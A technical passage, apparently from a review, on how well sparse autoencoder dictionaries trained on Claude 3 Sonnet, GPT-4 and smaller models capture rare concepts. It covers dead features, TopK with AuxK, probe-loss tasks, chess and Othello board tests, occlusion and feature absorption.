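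The way developers choose training budgets could make rare concepts even harder to capture. When Templeton and colleagues tested how best to divide computing power, the number of features that gave the lowest loss grew somewhat faster than the number of training steps. If developers followed that pattern, a larger dictionary would be trained on slightly fewer examples of each concept at its threshold than a smaller one would. That would save computing power, but it conflicts with the assumption that every concept needs the same number of examples.

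The three dictionaries span a factor of about 11 in alive features, and the estimate extends the 1/*N* relation by a further factor of 85 to reach a billion. A small error in the exponent would not change the estimate much. If the threshold fell in proportion to $N^{-0.9}$, for example, the required number would be about 1.6 billion. That error would be hard to detect on a logarithmic plot, because it would shift the threshold of the largest dictionary relative to the smallest by only about 28%. A larger danger is that the relation changes altogether, for instance because features begin to accumulate on common manifolds, or because Sonnet has no direction for many concepts that rare, in which case no dictionary could find them.

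The test for dead features would also have to change. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of being active in a sample of 10 million, so the test that Templeton and colleagues used would classify almost all such features as dead, even if they worked perfectly.

### Frequency in the model's data or the dictionary's data

A concept's frequency in the text used to train Sonnet might matter because it could affect whether the model represents the concept at all. Its frequency in the text used to train the dictionary might also matter, because it affects how much a feature for the concept would reduce the loss. The two mixtures of text were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was generally rare in the other, and Templeton and colleagues say it is unclear how far the result depends on each frequency.

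The comparison between dictionaries answers part of this question, because all three use activations from the same model. If the largest dictionary has a feature for an animal that occurs once in 5 million tokens and the smallest does not, Sonnet must represent something about that animal that the smallest dictionary missed. This reasoning doesn't apply to concepts missing from all three. Sonnet might have a direction for an element too rare for the largest dictionary, which a bigger one would find, or its training data might have mentioned the element too seldom for it to form one.

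The September 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that adding text about biological weapons to the training data for a Sonnet dictionary produced more detailed features on that subject. Since Sonnet had not changed, the difference must have come from the dictionary's training data. A concept's frequency in Sonnet's training text may still have an effect, for example by making common concepts produce stronger activations.

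The billion-feature estimate applies to concepts that occur once in a billion tokens of the dictionary's training text, and researchers can choose that text. The measured threshold suggests that if they made such a concept a hundred times more frequent, or once in 10 million tokens, a dictionary with 11.7 million alive features would have slightly better than an even chance of including it. To do this, they would have to know in advance which concept they were looking for.

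### Three dictionaries and one run of each

Templeton and colleagues also did not separate the effect of dictionary size from that of the amount of training text. They chose the number of training steps for the largest dictionary to give the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, and they do not report how much text each of the three dictionaries was trained on. If the largest was trained on the most text, the additional examples may explain some of its success with rare concepts. Training several dictionaries of the same size on different amounts of text would show how much the amount of text matters.

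The published study also describes only one dictionary of each size. Training starts from random values, so different runs can produce different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that standard autoencoders trained on identical data sometimes share as little as 30% of their features. Claude's dictionaries were of this standard type, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. A second dictionary of the same size might well have had features for different concepts near the threshold.

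It is less clear how much this would change the overall curve. Song and colleagues found that a feature's chance of reappearing in a second training run rose gradually with its frequency, both in artificial data and in the activations of real language models. This fits the gradual slope of the Sonnet curve. Features for very common elements should be stable, so the upper end of the curve probably would be too, but the result for any individual concept near the middle could easily change.

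They also counted how often each token appears in a million-token sample of the Pile, a large collection of text, and found a Zipf distribution with a long tail of rare tokens. This supports the Zipf argument for the raw text, but tokens are not concepts. Many concepts take several tokens to express, and many features represent things that no single word names.

### Rare features that look dead

The number of alive features is essential to the rule, and it is least certain for the largest dictionary. The test for dead features used a sample of 10 million tokens. If a feature is active on average once in 11.7 million tokens, the chance that it is never active in the sample is

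$$\left(1-\frac{1}{11{,}700{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.85} \approx 0.43$$

A working feature of that frequency therefore has about a 43% chance of being classed as dead. The chance is about 2.5% for a feature at the threshold of the middle dictionary and less than 0.01% for one at the threshold of the smallest. This error could make much difference only to the count for the largest dictionary.

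The calculation treats each mention as a single active token. If a feature is active on three tokens per mention and tokens are sampled independently, the chance of missing it falls to about 8%. If the three tokens always enter the sample together, as they would in a sample of whole passages, the chance stays at 43%. A sample of 100 million tokens would remove most of the doubt in either case, since the chance of missing even a feature with one active token per mention would be about 0.02%.

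If all the features classed as dead in the largest dictionary were working but rare, the true *N* would be 33.6 million. Multiplying by that number would move the dictionary's curve by a factor of nearly three, and it would no longer overlap with the other two. The overlap is therefore some evidence that most of these features really are unused. It cannot rule out a smaller error, because a true *N* of 15 million would move the curve by only about 28%.

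This error also cannot explain why the threshold is slightly lower than 1/*N*, because the threshold was lower in all three dictionaries, including the smallest, where almost no working features at the threshold would have been classed as dead.

### Frequency in a vision model

Klotz and colleagues found a similar effect when they matched features to labelled attributes in bird photographs. Very few of the photographs show purple underparts, and none of the four images they retrieved for the best-matching feature did. They attribute this to the autoencoder having too few examples to learn a feature for purple underparts.

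This single case doesn't show where a threshold might lie. In tests on bird photographs, the effect of dictionary size depended on the type of autoencoder. BatchTopK autoencoders matched the labelled attributes best with 512 features and did worse at larger sizes, while TopK autoencoders generally improved up to 2,048. The comparison subtracts an untrained autoencoder's score at each size, since a larger dictionary gets a better score by chance alone. The Sonnet study had no comparable baseline, although a random feature is unlikely to get an explanation that names a particular chemical element.

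## GPT-4's dictionary and its 61 classification tasks

OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, about half the size of Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, and tested it differently. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, whose results OpenAI first released in 2024. The researchers drew up 61 distinctions that they thought a good dictionary might capture, such as whether a text is in French, and measured how well the best single feature tracked each one. The version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, does not check the dictionary against lists such as chemical elements or London boroughs.

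### The TopK rule

The autoencoder reads the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, whereas Anthropic's reads it halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end, where they expected many features, but not one already specialised for predicting the next token. They trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens in passages of 64 tokens, so no activation could reflect more than the 63 tokens before it.

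Their main departure from Anthropic's method was the rule that decides which features are active. An L1 penalty controls this only indirectly, because researchers have to choose λ, train the autoencoder and then see how many features are active on a typical token. Gao and colleagues used TopK, a rule that dates from 2013:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big)$$

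Each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of one feature, and **b** is the constant vector that the decoder adds back. TopK keeps the *k* largest results and sets the others to zero. Because exactly *k* features are active on every token, the training loss needs no sparsity penalty. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a small extra term to deal with dead features.

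In the invented lithium example from the first section, the activation's products with the five features were 3.2, 5.2, 1.2, 0.1 and −0.96. If *k* is 3, TopK keeps the first three at full strength, and the reconstruction is (3.2, 3.12, 4.16, 1.2). Its squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.13 when an offset of −0.2 weakened every active feature. TopK removes the faint signal for football because it ranks fourth, without weakening the features it keeps.

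The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, however much it has to represent. If *k* were 2 in the example, the feature for instructions would disappear too and the error would rise to 1.45. Gao and colleagues think a fixed number is probably not ideal and would rather fix the average. In the comments on a forum post also titled *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of the researchers added that the feature ranked just below the cut-off almost always has a value well above zero. TopK therefore regularly switches off features that the encoder had detected to some degree.

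### How the features stayed alive

When Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent dead features, up to 90% of a dictionary's features died. In their GPT-4 dictionary, 7% were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest Sonnet dictionary by the same test. The GPT-4 dictionary therefore has about 15 million live features, more than the roughly 12 million in the Sonnet dictionary, which is twice its size.

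Gao and colleagues credit two measures for most of the improvement. One was to choose each feature's initial direction at random, start its encoder vector pointing the same way, and then let training change the two separately. A feature therefore starts out active on inputs that resemble its direction, where adding that direction is most likely to help.

The other measure is an extra term in the loss, called AuxK. During training, the program flags a feature as dead if it has not been active for, typically, 10 million tokens. For each token it then computes the error that the active features leave, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, picks the few hundred dead features with the highest values (512 is typical), and uses them alone to build a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of that error. The full loss is

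$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2$$

with α usually set to 1/32. The second term pulls dead features towards whatever the live ones are failing to represent. It adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

This remedy may work against the rarest concepts. A working feature that is active once in 50 million tokens has about an 82% chance of looking dead at any given moment, so the program would usually be training it on unrelated errors. Gao and colleagues describe one activation in 10 million tokens as "in some sense the minimum density", although the small weight on the extra term may let some features be rarer. If the relation Templeton and colleagues found for Sonnet also held for GPT-4, a dictionary with 15 million alive features would have an even chance of including concepts that occur slightly less than once in 15 million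 tokens, which is below this minimum. Gao and colleagues did not measure how coverage depends on frequency, so a low share of dead features is not evidence that the dictionary covers rare concepts well.

### The 61 tasks

Each task is a set of texts with yes-or-no labels. Gao and colleagues took most of the sets from existing collections, which fall into the following groups.

| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
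|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 21 | "blood pressure", "living room", "prime factors" |
| Language identification | 9 | French, Greek, Swedish |
| Question answering and reasoning | 9 | science exams, common sense, the duration of events |
| Facts about people from Wikidata | 8 | gender, whether the person is alive, six occupations |
| Topic of a news article | 4 | sport, business |
| Ethics | 4 | justice, virtue, utilitarianism, deontology |
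| Sentiment and toxicity | 2 | product reviews, abusive comments |
| Grammar and word meaning | 2 | whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Origin or format of a text | 2 | output of GPT-2, base64 code |

A single feature is much more likely to suffice for some tasks than for others. A feature for Swedish is plausible, but one that is active whenever an answer to a physics question is correct would be far more surprising, since each answer depends on different knowledge.

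Half of the tasks concern phrases or languages, and these are most like the entries on Anthropic's lists. But the phrases are all common. "High school" and "credit card" must occur far more often than once in 15 million tokens, so a dictionary this large should have features for them if it follows anything like the pattern in Sonnet. A list that also included phrases as rare as the least-mentioned chemical elements would have been a much harder test of coverage.

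### Probe loss

For every task, the researchers trained a very simple classifier, or probe, on each feature in turn and recorded the lowest loss that any feature achieved. In symbols, the score for a task is

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-y\log\sigma(w z_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i+b)\big)\Big]$$

Here *y* is the label, 1 or 0, and $z_i$ is the value of feature *i* before TopK removes the smaller values. The probe multiplies $z_i$ by a weight *w* and adds an offset *b*, and σ turns the result into a probability. The loss is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability, and largest when the probe is confident and wrong. Because the formula uses values from before the cut-off, a feature can score well even on texts where it ranked too low to be active.

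As an illustration, take 100 passages, half of them in French, and suppose that each feature is simply on (1) or off (0).

| Feature | On for French passages | On for other passages | Loss of its best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.325 |
| Formal speeches | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.673 |
| Numbers | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.693 |

The best probe on the first feature has a weight of about 4.39 and an offset of about −2.20, which gives French a probability of 90% when the feature is on and 10% when it is off. The loss is 0.105 for each of the 90 passages it classifies correctly and 2.303 for each of the 10 mistakes, for an average of 0.325. The feature for numbers carries no information about language, so its best probe gives French a probability of 50% for every passage, with a loss of 0.693. The score for the task is the lowest of the three losses, 0.325. Gao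 and colleagues then averaged the scores of all 61 tasks.

When the search for the best feature covers 15 million candidates, some will match any set of labels by luck. By a rough calculation, if a task had only 100 labelled texts, the best of 15 million unrelated features would lower the loss from 0.693 to about 0.55. With 1,000 texts, it would lower the loss only to about 0.68. Gao and colleagues do not report how many texts each task had, or whether they scored the winning feature on texts not used to choose it. A later set of tests, *SAEBench* (2025), does specify this. For each of its 35 yes-or-no tasks, it trains the probe on 4,000 examples and scores it on 1,000 others. The tasks are drawn from five datasets and include identifying occupations in short biographies and programming languages on GitHub.

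### Scores for the three GPT-4 dictionaries

Gao and colleagues tracked the average probe loss while they trained GPT-4 dictionaries with 128,000, 1 million and 16 million features. They also calculated a baseline loss of 0.600 for probes that could use any single number in the residual stream instead of a feature. If the labels in each task were evenly split, an on-off signal that was right about 71% of the time would give about the same loss.

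The dictionaries beat the baseline, and their scores improved throughout training, even though training used no labels. This is the study's strongest evidence that the features correspond to something recognisable.

In the largest dictionary, features that did well on the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens. The delay helps rule out luck from searching so many features. The dictionary had all 16 million from the start, so luck would have produced good scores immediately.

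The delay is more likely to come from the slow learning of very large dictionaries than from the rarity of the concepts, since a phrase that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared some 10,000 times in the first 10 billion. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train a GPT-4 dictionary until its loss stops falling grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where *n* is the dictionary's size. By that rule, a dictionary with 16 million features needs about 23 times as many tokens as one with 128,000. They did not have the computing power to train the largest one that far, so its final scores may understate what it would achieve if fully trained. Comparing the three dictionaries would therefore mix the effects of size and incomplete training.

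The baseline is weak because single numbers in the residual stream need not stand for anything. A dictionary could beat them and still miss much of what the activation contains. A probe that can use the whole activation is a tougher comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, using published dictionaries for two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some tasks were expected to be hard, such as telling which headlines had run on a front page. On average, probes that used dictionary features did worse than an ordinary logistic regression on the full activation. The activations contained information about the labels that was harder to extract from the dictionary features. The result doesn't carry over directly to GPT-4, but it shows why a score better than 0.600 is a poor measure of how much a dictionary misses.

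### The trend with size in GPT-2 small

The clearest published evidence that larger dictionaries score better comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained many dictionaries on it, varying the dictionary size and *k*, the number of features active on each token. Larger dictionaries generally had lower probe loss. Raising *k* also helped at first, but scores were worse at *k* = 512, which is close to the number of dimensions and leaves many features active on a large share of tokens. TopK autoencoders generally beat the older ReLU autoencoders, and both did far better than individual dimensions of the residual stream.

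These results are not a good substitute for missing GPT-4 data. The online edition of the tests, Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), cautions that most of its measures are for comparing dictionaries trained on the same model. A model's abilities affect the score, because no dictionary can have a feature for a distinction that the model doesn't make. GPT-2 small would probably do badly on the science and ethics questions with any dictionary.

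### Limits of an average

Gao and colleagues call their measure noisy and suggest that more and better tasks would improve it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a later paper by Chanin, found similar problems in the standard tests. It audited the measures in *SAEBench* in three ways, including repeating each with different random seeds on a single dictionary. Two measures failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. Sparse probing, the measure most similar to OpenAI's, was not one of the two, but the remaining measures were also noisier and worse at distinguishing good dictionaries from bad ones than expected.

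For measuring coverage, averaging is a bigger problem than noise. If 20 tasks had a nearly perfect feature, with a loss of 0.05, and the other 41 had none, with a loss of 0.69, the average would be 0.48. It would also be 0.48 if every task had a mediocre feature. Only the first case resembles the result of checking a list of concepts, where some have features and others do not. Gao and colleagues also plotted the largest dictionary's scores by task, which helps, but they combined the nine languages into one line and did the same for the phrases, the occupations and the news topics. These four groups contain 40 of the 61 tasks. A dictionary with a feature for "human rights" but not "trial court" would look the same on the plot as one with the reverse.

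Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the random feature activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning, though they thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might solve this. They also warn that passages of 64 tokens may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Some of the question-answering sets normally come with much longer passages.

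### What each test can detect

The two companies' tests score a concept differently when it is split across several features. In the French example, suppose a larger dictionary replaced the one French feature with two, one for French legal text and one for everyday French. Each is on for 25 of the 50 French passages and never for anything else. Together they identify the language perfectly, but the best probe on either one alone has a loss of about 0.48, worse than the 0.325 for the original, imperfect feature. Anthropic's rule accepts a feature for part of a concept, so it would count French as covered in both dictionaries. Probe loss can therefore get worse when a dictionary has only become more detailed.

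Probe loss has the advantage of measuring how a feature behaves over many texts, including texts where the concept is absent. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the concern that a name such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is misleading, because it fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, by an eyeball estimate from Anthropic's graph. A list check that uses one prompt per concept would never reveal this. A probe would reveal it if the irrelevant activations were strong, but if they were all weak, the probe could set its offset to ignore them and still score well. The probe also tests every feature in the dictionary, so it cannot miss one because it ranks sixth, and no human has to judge a written explanation.

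A low probe loss does not show what a feature represents. A feature for universities might predict quite well whether a biography describes a researcher. Whether a low loss means the concept was found depends on the texts labeled "no". If a task compared passages about lithium with ordinary prose, a general chemistry feature might score very well, and one would wrongly conclude that lithium had its own feature. Comparing lithium with other elements would expose the mistake. In a list check, the rater would see an explanation such as "chemistry" and reject the match.

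A failure is also harder to interpret in OpenAI's test. When a borough has no feature, the cause is probably a gap in the dictionary or in the search. But when no feature does well on a task about deontology, GPT-4 may not represent the distinction in a single direction, and then no dictionary could have a feature for it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural." One of them also wrote in the forum discussion that sparse autoencoders might not efficiently capture every kind of information, and gave circular features as an example.

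One could combine the two designs by taking a complete list, such as the 32 boroughs, and training a probe for each borough to distinguish passages about it from passages about the other 31. Testing the probes on new passages would show how many boroughs the dictionary covers, which ones it misses, and how reliably each feature responds.

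## Controlled tests where the correct features are known

No one has a full list of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, so no one can check their dictionaries against one. Researchers can do this for smaller models on narrow tasks, where they can list the concepts and use probes or interventions to confirm that the model represents them. If the dictionary then has no feature for one of these concepts, the dictionary is missing a concept that the model has.

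### Chess and Othello boards

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained only on records of 16 million human chess games and the other only on records of 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The records list moves without showing the board, but a model has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves, and the chess model's predictions are legal 99.8% of the time. Linear probes on the activations after the sixth of eight layers recover the board almost perfectly, so both models represent the board's contents as directions in their activations.

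The expected concepts are facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of them (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128 (two colours of disc on 64 squares).

Karvonen and colleagues scored each feature as a detector for each fact. Precision is the share of positions with the feature on in which the fact is true. Recall is the share of positions with the fact true in which the feature is on. The F1 score combines them:

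$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and the researchers tried ten fractions from 0 to 0.9. Their coverage measure is the F1 of the best feature for each fact, averaged over all the facts. A coverage of 0.5 therefore means an average F1 of 0.5, whereas for the London boroughs it would mean that half the boroughs have a feature.

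Their second measure, board reconstruction, allows several features to cover a fact together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found every feature with a precision of at least 95% for some fact. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of the features that were precise for it was on, and calculated the F1 of the predicted board.

The two measures can differ. Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and three features each respond to a different arrangement that includes it, such as a knight on f3 with a pawn on e4. Each feature is on in 30 of those positions, with no overlap, and nowhere else. Every feature has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3, so the best F1 for a single feature is 0.46. With all three features combined, the knight can be identified in 90 positions, for an F1 of 0.95.

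The real results have this pattern. The table gives the best scores for each method, including dictionaries trained on a copy of the model with random weights.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

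The dictionaries contain most of the information about the board, but they seldom have one feature per fact. A breakdown in the paper's appendix gives lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference. Lack of room probably isn't why single-fact features are missing, since the dictionaries had 4,096 or 8,192 features, at least five times the number of chess facts. Most of the facts probably aren't too rare either, since a position can contain up to 32 pieces. A more likely reason is that a feature for a common arrangement of pieces lets the autoencoder describe the position with fewer active features.

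The dictionaries with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good by the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the chess model to test more strategic properties, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Here are the F1 scores for some of them.

| Property of the position | Linear probe | Best feature | Best feature, random model |
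|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Check is the clearest success. The feature for having a queen scores almost as well, but a dictionary trained on a random model scores 0.93, so most of that score may come from surface patterns in the text, such as how long the game has lasted. The dictionary scores low on giving check, forks and pins, but the probes suggest different causes. A probe finds a good direction for giving check, which the dictionary misses. Even the probes do poorly on forks and pins, so the model may not represent them linearly at all.

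An informal experiment from early 2024, on a less accurate Othello model, counted the facts that had good detectors instead of averaging scores. Probes could reliably detect 180 facts about whether a square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's. A dictionary with 1,024 features had good detectors for only 9 of them, all for whether a square was empty. The count rose to 33 after the experimenter tried earlier layers and let the encoder and decoder learn separate weights. These results, 5% and 18% of the facts, are much worse than a coverage of 0.52 suggests, partly because a mediocre detector adds to an average but not to a count.

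The dictionaries may not be to blame for this. A probe learns whatever distinction its labels specify, but the model may work with arrangements of pieces instead of single squares, and a dictionary might represent those correctly. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the two methods on an Othello model and concluded that autoencoders give better insight into features composed of several parts. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their measures depend on what researchers expect to find. But a low score is still informative to someone checking whether a dictionary has a feature for a particular concept, because that person has the same expectations.

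### A reference dictionary for one kind of sentence

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a good dictionary by hand to compare with learned ones. They chose a task that GPT-2 small performs well, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research had traced how the model arrives at "Mary". The giver's name, the recipient's name and which name comes first determine its answer.

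The researchers made one feature for each possible value. The direction for "the giver is John" is the average activation over all sentences in which John is the giver, minus the average over all sentences. To rebuild an activation, one adds three of these directions to the overall average.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these directions. They subtracted the direction for Mary and added the direction for another name, which should make the model answer with the new name. More than 80% of the time, its answers matched those it gave when they instead inserted an activation from a real sentence containing the other name. The model therefore has usable directions for these concepts, and a learned dictionary could in principle find them.

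Learned dictionaries did worse than the hand-built one. Those trained only on sentences of this type could sometimes change the answer, but they needed to alter more features to do so. Those trained on ordinary web text often needed changes to 32 or more features to have a measurable effect, and did about as poorly as a control dictionary with random directions. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned the training exhaustively, so better dictionaries may be possible.

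They also ran a kind of list check, looking for features that matched 216 first names. They studied an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, at a point where its activations contain both the giver's and the recipient's name. Removing the giver's name affected the model's answer about as much as removing the recipient's. They counted a feature as a match if its F1 was at least 0.5. Across a wide range of settings, the dictionaries often had a feature for every recipient, but never for more than 22 of the 216 givers (about 10%).

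Frequency cannot easily explain this gap, because the same names fill both roles. The likely cause is that the recipients' directions were slightly longer than the givers', meaning the model represented recipients more strongly. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the recipients' directions, the dictionaries gained features for givers and lost features for recipients. They call this effect occlusion, and they reproduced it with random vectors of matching lengths. A London borough could lack a feature for the same reason, if Sonnet represents it less strongly than something that usually accompanies it, and the rule of thumb based on frequency would not predict such a gap.

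The order of the names, which has only two possible values, had the opposite problem. The learned dictionaries split it among ten or more features, each active on a seemingly arbitrary subset of sentences. An artificial example showed that such a dictionary can have a lower training loss than one with the two correct features, even with unlimited data.

The quality of the reference dictionary depends on the three properties used to build it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions of the sentences might fit the model equally well. They also studied only one task in one model.

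### Words that a feature skips

Spelling gives a much longer list with indisputable answers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to give the first letters of words. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters and compared it with the most similar feature in each of many published dictionaries, and found that no dictionary's features matched the probes.

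Feature 6510 in a dictionary for the model's third layer seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short". The probe still classified "short" as starting with S, and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether feature 1085 was also supplying first-letter information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth that of feature 6510. But it was about five times as active on "short", so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. After they removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe, switching it off had no significant effect.

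They call this feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on certain cases because a more specific feature has taken over its role there. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples of feature 6510 would not notice the gap. Another dictionary instead had separate features for lowercase and capital L, which together still cover the letter.

The sparsity penalty rewards absorption whenever one concept always comes with another. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Chanin and colleagues consider a dictionary with two features, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

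$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{f}_2,\quad \mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{f}_2,\quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1,\quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1$$

On any other S word, the activation is $\mathbf{f}_1$, so the first feature has a value of 1 and the second is off. On "short", the activation is $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$. The first feature then has a value of 1 − δ and the second a value of 1, and the reconstruction is

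$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so absorption does not increase the error term of the loss. But the two feature values on "short" sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ rises. Suppose 25% of words start with S and 5% of all words are "short". Without absorption, the average sum of the feature values is 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. With full absorption, it is 0.25.

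This proof uses a simpler penalty than the Sonnet dictionaries, whose penalty multiplies each feature's value by the length of its direction. With full absorption, the direction for "short" has a length of √2, so the Sonnet penalty in the example falls only to about 0.27, which weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it. Under TopK, the rule OpenAI used for GPT-4, absorption frees a place for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial test of BatchTopK, a closely related rule.

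In another artificial test, they trained an autoencoder with four features on data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, it recovered all four. When the second occurred only together with the first, the first feature was inactive whenever the second was active. Milder versions produced partial absorption. If the second direction occurred without the first 5% of the time, the first feature stayed active when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

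Absorption appeared in every dictionary the researchers tested and was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their count is conservative because it includes only words on which the general features were completely inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

### What one prompt cannot detect

If Templeton and colleagues had included "words starting with S" in their list check, the result would have depended on the word in the prompt. Most S words would have activated feature 6510, so a rater would have recorded that the concept had a feature. With "short", the rater would probably have recorded the concept as missing. In either case, the rater would not have learned that the feature exists but has exceptions.

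More prompts would help, though it could take many. If a feature is inactive on 5% of the words it should respond to, one randomly chosen prompt has a 5% chance of exposing the problem, 20 prompts have a 64% chance and 60 have a 95% chance. The prompts would also have to include the kinds of mention that the feature misses. For example, a feature for Hackney might be inactive on mentions of Hackney Marshes because a more specific feature has absorbed them. Sixty sentences about Hackney's council would not reveal this.

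Absorption probably affects broad concepts more than specific ones, because broad concepts have many common special cases. In Chanin and colleagues' examples, the specific feature works normally and the general one has the gaps. Boroughs and chemical elements are fairly specific, so testing a list of them may make features look more reliable than they are. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behavior as concepts that users would need a feature to track fully. A feature for deception could respond to most lies in a set of test passages and still be inactive on a familiar type of fraud that has its own feature.

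Absorption may also help explain why Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries were, on average, less sensitive to new text with the same meaning. Larger dictionaries have more specific features, which could take over cases from general ones. The study did not depend on knowing the correct features, so it cannot by itself separate absorption from other causes.

### Later benchmarks

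*SAEBench* made the spelling test one of its eight standard measures and applied all eight to more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. Its version of the test also counts partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed part. It works at every layer, whereas the original stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because the model had by then moved the first-letter information to another token.

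Two other measures in the set test whether a small group of features contains everything the model represents about a concept. For one of them, the researchers start with a classifier that relies on a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. They switch off about 20 gender features and see whether the classifier improves. If other features still carry the information about gender, it will improve only a little. This is a stricter test than finding one feature that is active at the right time.

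The training method seems to matter. Matryoshka dictionaries contain nested smaller dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation on their own. They had the best scores for absorption and for detecting labelled concepts, and their advantage grew with dictionary size, though they were slightly worse at reconstruction. The smaller nested dictionaries have too few features to give every special case its own, which presumably protects the general features. Even so, methods that do not use dictionaries did better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

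*Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes dictionaries with an explicit hierarchy, still uses the first-letter test and counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. This threshold is lenient, because a feature that was never active on the wrong words could reach an F1 of 0.4 while missing three quarters of the right ones. The same dictionary could look nearly complete or very incomplete depending on the threshold, and the list check for Sonnet has no numerical threshold.

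### From small models to Claude and GPT-4

These tests use models and dictionaries that are tiny by commercial standards. The largest Gemma dictionary in the absorption study has about 65,000 features, while Anthropic's largest for Sonnet has about 500 times as many. How well a result from these tests applies to Sonnet or GPT-4 depends on what caused it.

Absorption is the problem most likely to carry over to larger models, because the argument for it doesn't depend on model size. It requires only a sparsity constraint, which both Sonnet's and GPT-4's dictionaries have, and concepts that form hierarchies. Language is full of these, since every borough is a place and every lithium battery is a battery. The argument doesn't show how often absorption happened in those dictionaries. The measured rates come from spelling, a property of individual words, and may differ for concepts such as cities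 or lies. Absorption increased with dictionary size, but only two sizes were compared, so extending the trend to 34 million features would be a guess.

Occlusion depends on how strongly a model represents each concept compared with others present at the same time. Makelov and colleagues could measure this because they had a reference dictionary. We have no such reference for the boroughs in Sonnet, so we can say only that occlusion might explain why some of them lack features.

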